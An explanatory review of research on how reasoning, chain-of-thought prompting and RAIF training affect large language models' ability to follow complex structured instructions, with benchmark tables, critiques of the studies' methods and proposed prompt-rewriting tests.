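In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (June 2025), Qin and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting often made ordinary models worse at following instructions. This prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, which might be expected to help if models have trouble recovering structure. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 72.6% to 68.3%, Ministral-8B's from 68.6% to 57.5%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 50.6% to 38.8%.

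The researchers blame shallow reasoning. In their examples, the models summarised the instruction in a few sentences without working out how its parts fit together, and then answered from the summary. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning averaged only 80 tokens.

They then trained the models to reason better, using a method called RAIF. The table shows ComplexBench scores for direct answers, for answers after chain-of-thought prompting, and for answers with reasoning after RAIF training. The Selection column includes Selection with Chain:

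| Model | Method | And | Chain | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct answer | 85.9 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 86.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| | After RAIF | 86.6 | 76.2 | 69.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Direct answer | 83.7 | 69.3 | 57.0 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 79.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| | After RAIF | 81.7 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct answer | 66.6 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 47.8 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
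| | After RAIF | 79.0 | 62.9 | 49.7 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen2.5-7B's score on plain lists didn't change, but its score fell by almost six points on Chain and almost three on Selection. This is consistent with its summaries keeping the constraints but losing the links between them.

The answer format may also explain why Chain suffered most in all three models. The prompt required the reasoning between one pair of tags and the final answer between another. In a Chain, a model might put the result of the first task in its reasoning and only the result of the last task in its answer. ComplexBench would then mark the first task and everything that depended on it as failed, even if the model had understood the order.

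A variant of the experiment also suggests that shallow reasoning isn't the whole problem. Qin and colleagues had models write their reasoning in one step, then answer in a second step, given both that reasoning and the original instruction. Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning was just as short, at 79 tokens, but its overall score rose to about 76%, above the 74.5% for direct answers. Its Chain and Selection scores were within about a point of its direct-answer scores. So shallow reasoning did this model little harm when it could respond to the original instruction in a separate step. The smallest model still did much worse than with direct answers (41.7% against 51.0%).

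Models that already reason at length benefit from doing so. On ComplexBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.2% with its reasoning and 78.6% when made to skip it, and QwQ-32B scored 84.5% and 69.8%. Reasoning also raised DeepSeek-R1's scores on CFBench and FollowBench, so it helps with plain lists of constraints as well as with structure, though the model's IFEval score was 89.65% either way. Skipping the reasoning may itself put these models at a disadvantage, because they learned in training to rely on it.

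### Training a model to reason about instructions

RAIF also uses reinforcement learning. A response earns 2 if it meets every active constraint, −2 if it meets none, and a partial reward otherwise. Its format adds or subtracts 1. During training, the model imitates responses by DeepSeek-R1 as well. The training data combine 13,000 complex instructions with about as many math problems.

To discourage shallow reasoning, Qin and colleagues compare responses to each prompt with and without reasoning, and skip the prompt if reasoning doesn't help enough. They write that this guarantees a causal link between the reasoning they keep and better instruction following. Their formula is much weaker than that. It keeps a prompt even if the best response with reasoning only ties with the worst one without it, so a prompt could pass the filter when reasoning lowers the average score.

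After training, Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on ComplexBench grew from 80 tokens to 299. Compared with answering directly, the model gained five points on Chain and more than three on Selection, but less than one on And, although scores there still had room to improve. The structure account predicts this pattern.

The smallest model shows a different pattern, gaining 12 to 14 points on all three types. Its failures fell by 37% on plain lists, 28% on Chain and 20% on Selection. Ministral improved on Selection but did slightly worse on the other two types, and a fourth model, DeepSeek-Qwen7B, got worse overall.

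Another experiment makes it doubtful that the structured instructions themselves taught Qwen2.5-7B to read structure. The table gives its ComplexBench score with reasoning after training on different data:

| Training data | ComplexBench |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| Complex instructions only | 63.9% |
| Math problems only | 73.8% |
| Both, in equal amounts | 77.4% |
| Five times as much math | 78.5% |

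Training on complex instructions alone lowered the score by eight points, while training on math problems, which contain no such instructions, raised it slightly. Training on both gave a higher score than training on either alone. The model may learn to reason at length from the math and then learn to apply that reasoning to the instructions. The runs differed in more than their data, because the math-only run used neither the filter nor the imitation of DeepSeek-R1. But those two parts can't explain most of the gain, since training on both kinds of data without them still gave a score of 76.3%.

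### Thinking helps with some constraints and hurts others

Newer models often have a built-in thinking mode that users can turn on or off. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, using the same weights and task prompts. Thinking lowered the all-pass rate by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it changed the result on 10–20% of the prompts, with some responses going from fail to pass and others from pass to fail.

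Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint into three groups. The table shows how thinking changed the per-constraint rate, in percentage points. The last column includes only pairs of responses with similar lengths:

| Group | Examples | All responses | Similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 kinds) | number of words, number of placeholders | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 |
| Precision (9 kinds) | no commas, all lowercase, an exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 |
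| Neutral (11 kinds) | required keywords, titles, JSON | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 |

He formed the groups after seeing which constraints improved and which got worse, so the Qwen3 results can't confirm the division. He got a better test by applying the same groups to results from four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Thinking raised all four models' scores on planning constraints by 11 to 20 points and lowered their scores on precision constraints by 5 to 10 points. Much of the Qwen3 models' loss on precision seems to come from changes in response length, since a longer response has more places for a stray comma.

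An average can therefore hide opposite effects. This may help explain why thinking helps a lot with LogicIF's procedures but only a little with EIFBench's long lists of constraints. It also makes composition types harder to compare, because a set of Chain prompts with many word counts would benefit more from thinking than a set with many comma bans, regardless of structure.

Senthil Kumar then checked whether the models wrote about a constraint before satisfying it. A separate model scored how closely each passage of the reasoning matched the constraint, and he took the highest score. For planning constraints, this score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). The reasoning matched the constraint more closely, on average, in the 39 cases where thinking turned a success into a failure than in the 73 cases where it turned a failure into a success.

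A model can therefore write about a requirement and still break it. The score measures only whether a passage is on the same topic, so a passage that restates a rule may score as well as one that works out how to follow it. For the same reason, the branch-by-branch reasoning that Mao and Chen found doesn't show that the models used the structure.

### Evidence from inside the models

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, gives more direct evidence. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment, the same copied verdict on whether a condition held led the models to produce different words depending on the second prompt's rule. A checklist of phrases can't explain this result. For simple if-then instructions, at least, the models computed whether the condition held and then used the answer.

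Senthil Kumar used the same method on constraints that a model met in only one of its two modes. He copied activations from the successful mode into the failing one while the model was processing the prompt, before it had written anything. At least one such copy corrected the failure in 52% of the 156 precision cases and 31% of the 59 planning cases. He suggests that success on planning constraints depends more on what the model works out during its reasoning, which copying at this stage can't supply.

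However, he copied in opposite directions to get the two figures, from thinking to no thinking for planning and from no thinking to thinking for precision. Some precision constraints may have been restored simply because the response became more like one written without thinking. The effect was also similar across early and late layers, whereas Thavarasa and Sukumar found a sharp change from verdict to answer between two neighbouring layers. Because IFEval has only plain lists, the experiment can't show how a model handles conditions or scope.

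Researchers could combine the two methods with LsrIF. If training on structured instructions improves reading, a trained model should carry a correct verdict in more of the prompts it previously failed. If the verdict was already correct before training, the improvement must come from a later step, such as picking the branch or following it.

### Rewriting the same instruction

A tester without access to a model's activations can change the prompt instead. The running example could keep all its requirements but appear as pseudo-code, a mixture of ordinary language and the layout of a program:

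```
write a summary: one sentence, at most 20 words
use the summary to write a reply:
    if the review is positive:
        begin with "Thank you"; stay under 40 words
    else:
        begin with "We are sorry"
        if the complaint is about delivery:
            sign "Delivery Team"
        else:
            sign "Support Team"
```

If a model did much better with this version than with the original prose, part of its difficulty must have been recovering the structure from the sentences. If it did no better, it more likely had trouble judging the review or meeting the constraints. The tester should also rewrite a plain list in the same layout, because indentation and line breaks might help with any prompt.

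LogicIF could already be used for such a test because each of its instructions exists as both computer code and an English description. ComplexBench's decomposition experiment is less suitable because it also turned the prompt into a conversation.

Reordering the branches and swapping their conditions can then show whether a model is reading the rule or guessing. An apology is a natural response to a complaint, so a model could begin with "We are sorry" without having read the rule. Suppose a model chooses the right opening for 95 of 100 reviews with the original prompt, for 94 when the negative branch comes first, and for only 60 when the conditions are swapped so that complaints call for "Thank you". The first two scores alone would suggest accurate reading, but the drop to 60 means that many of the earlier successes probably came from what replies to complaints usually say. Arbitrary openings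 such as "Green" and "Blue" would avoid this problem, because only the rule connects them with the review.
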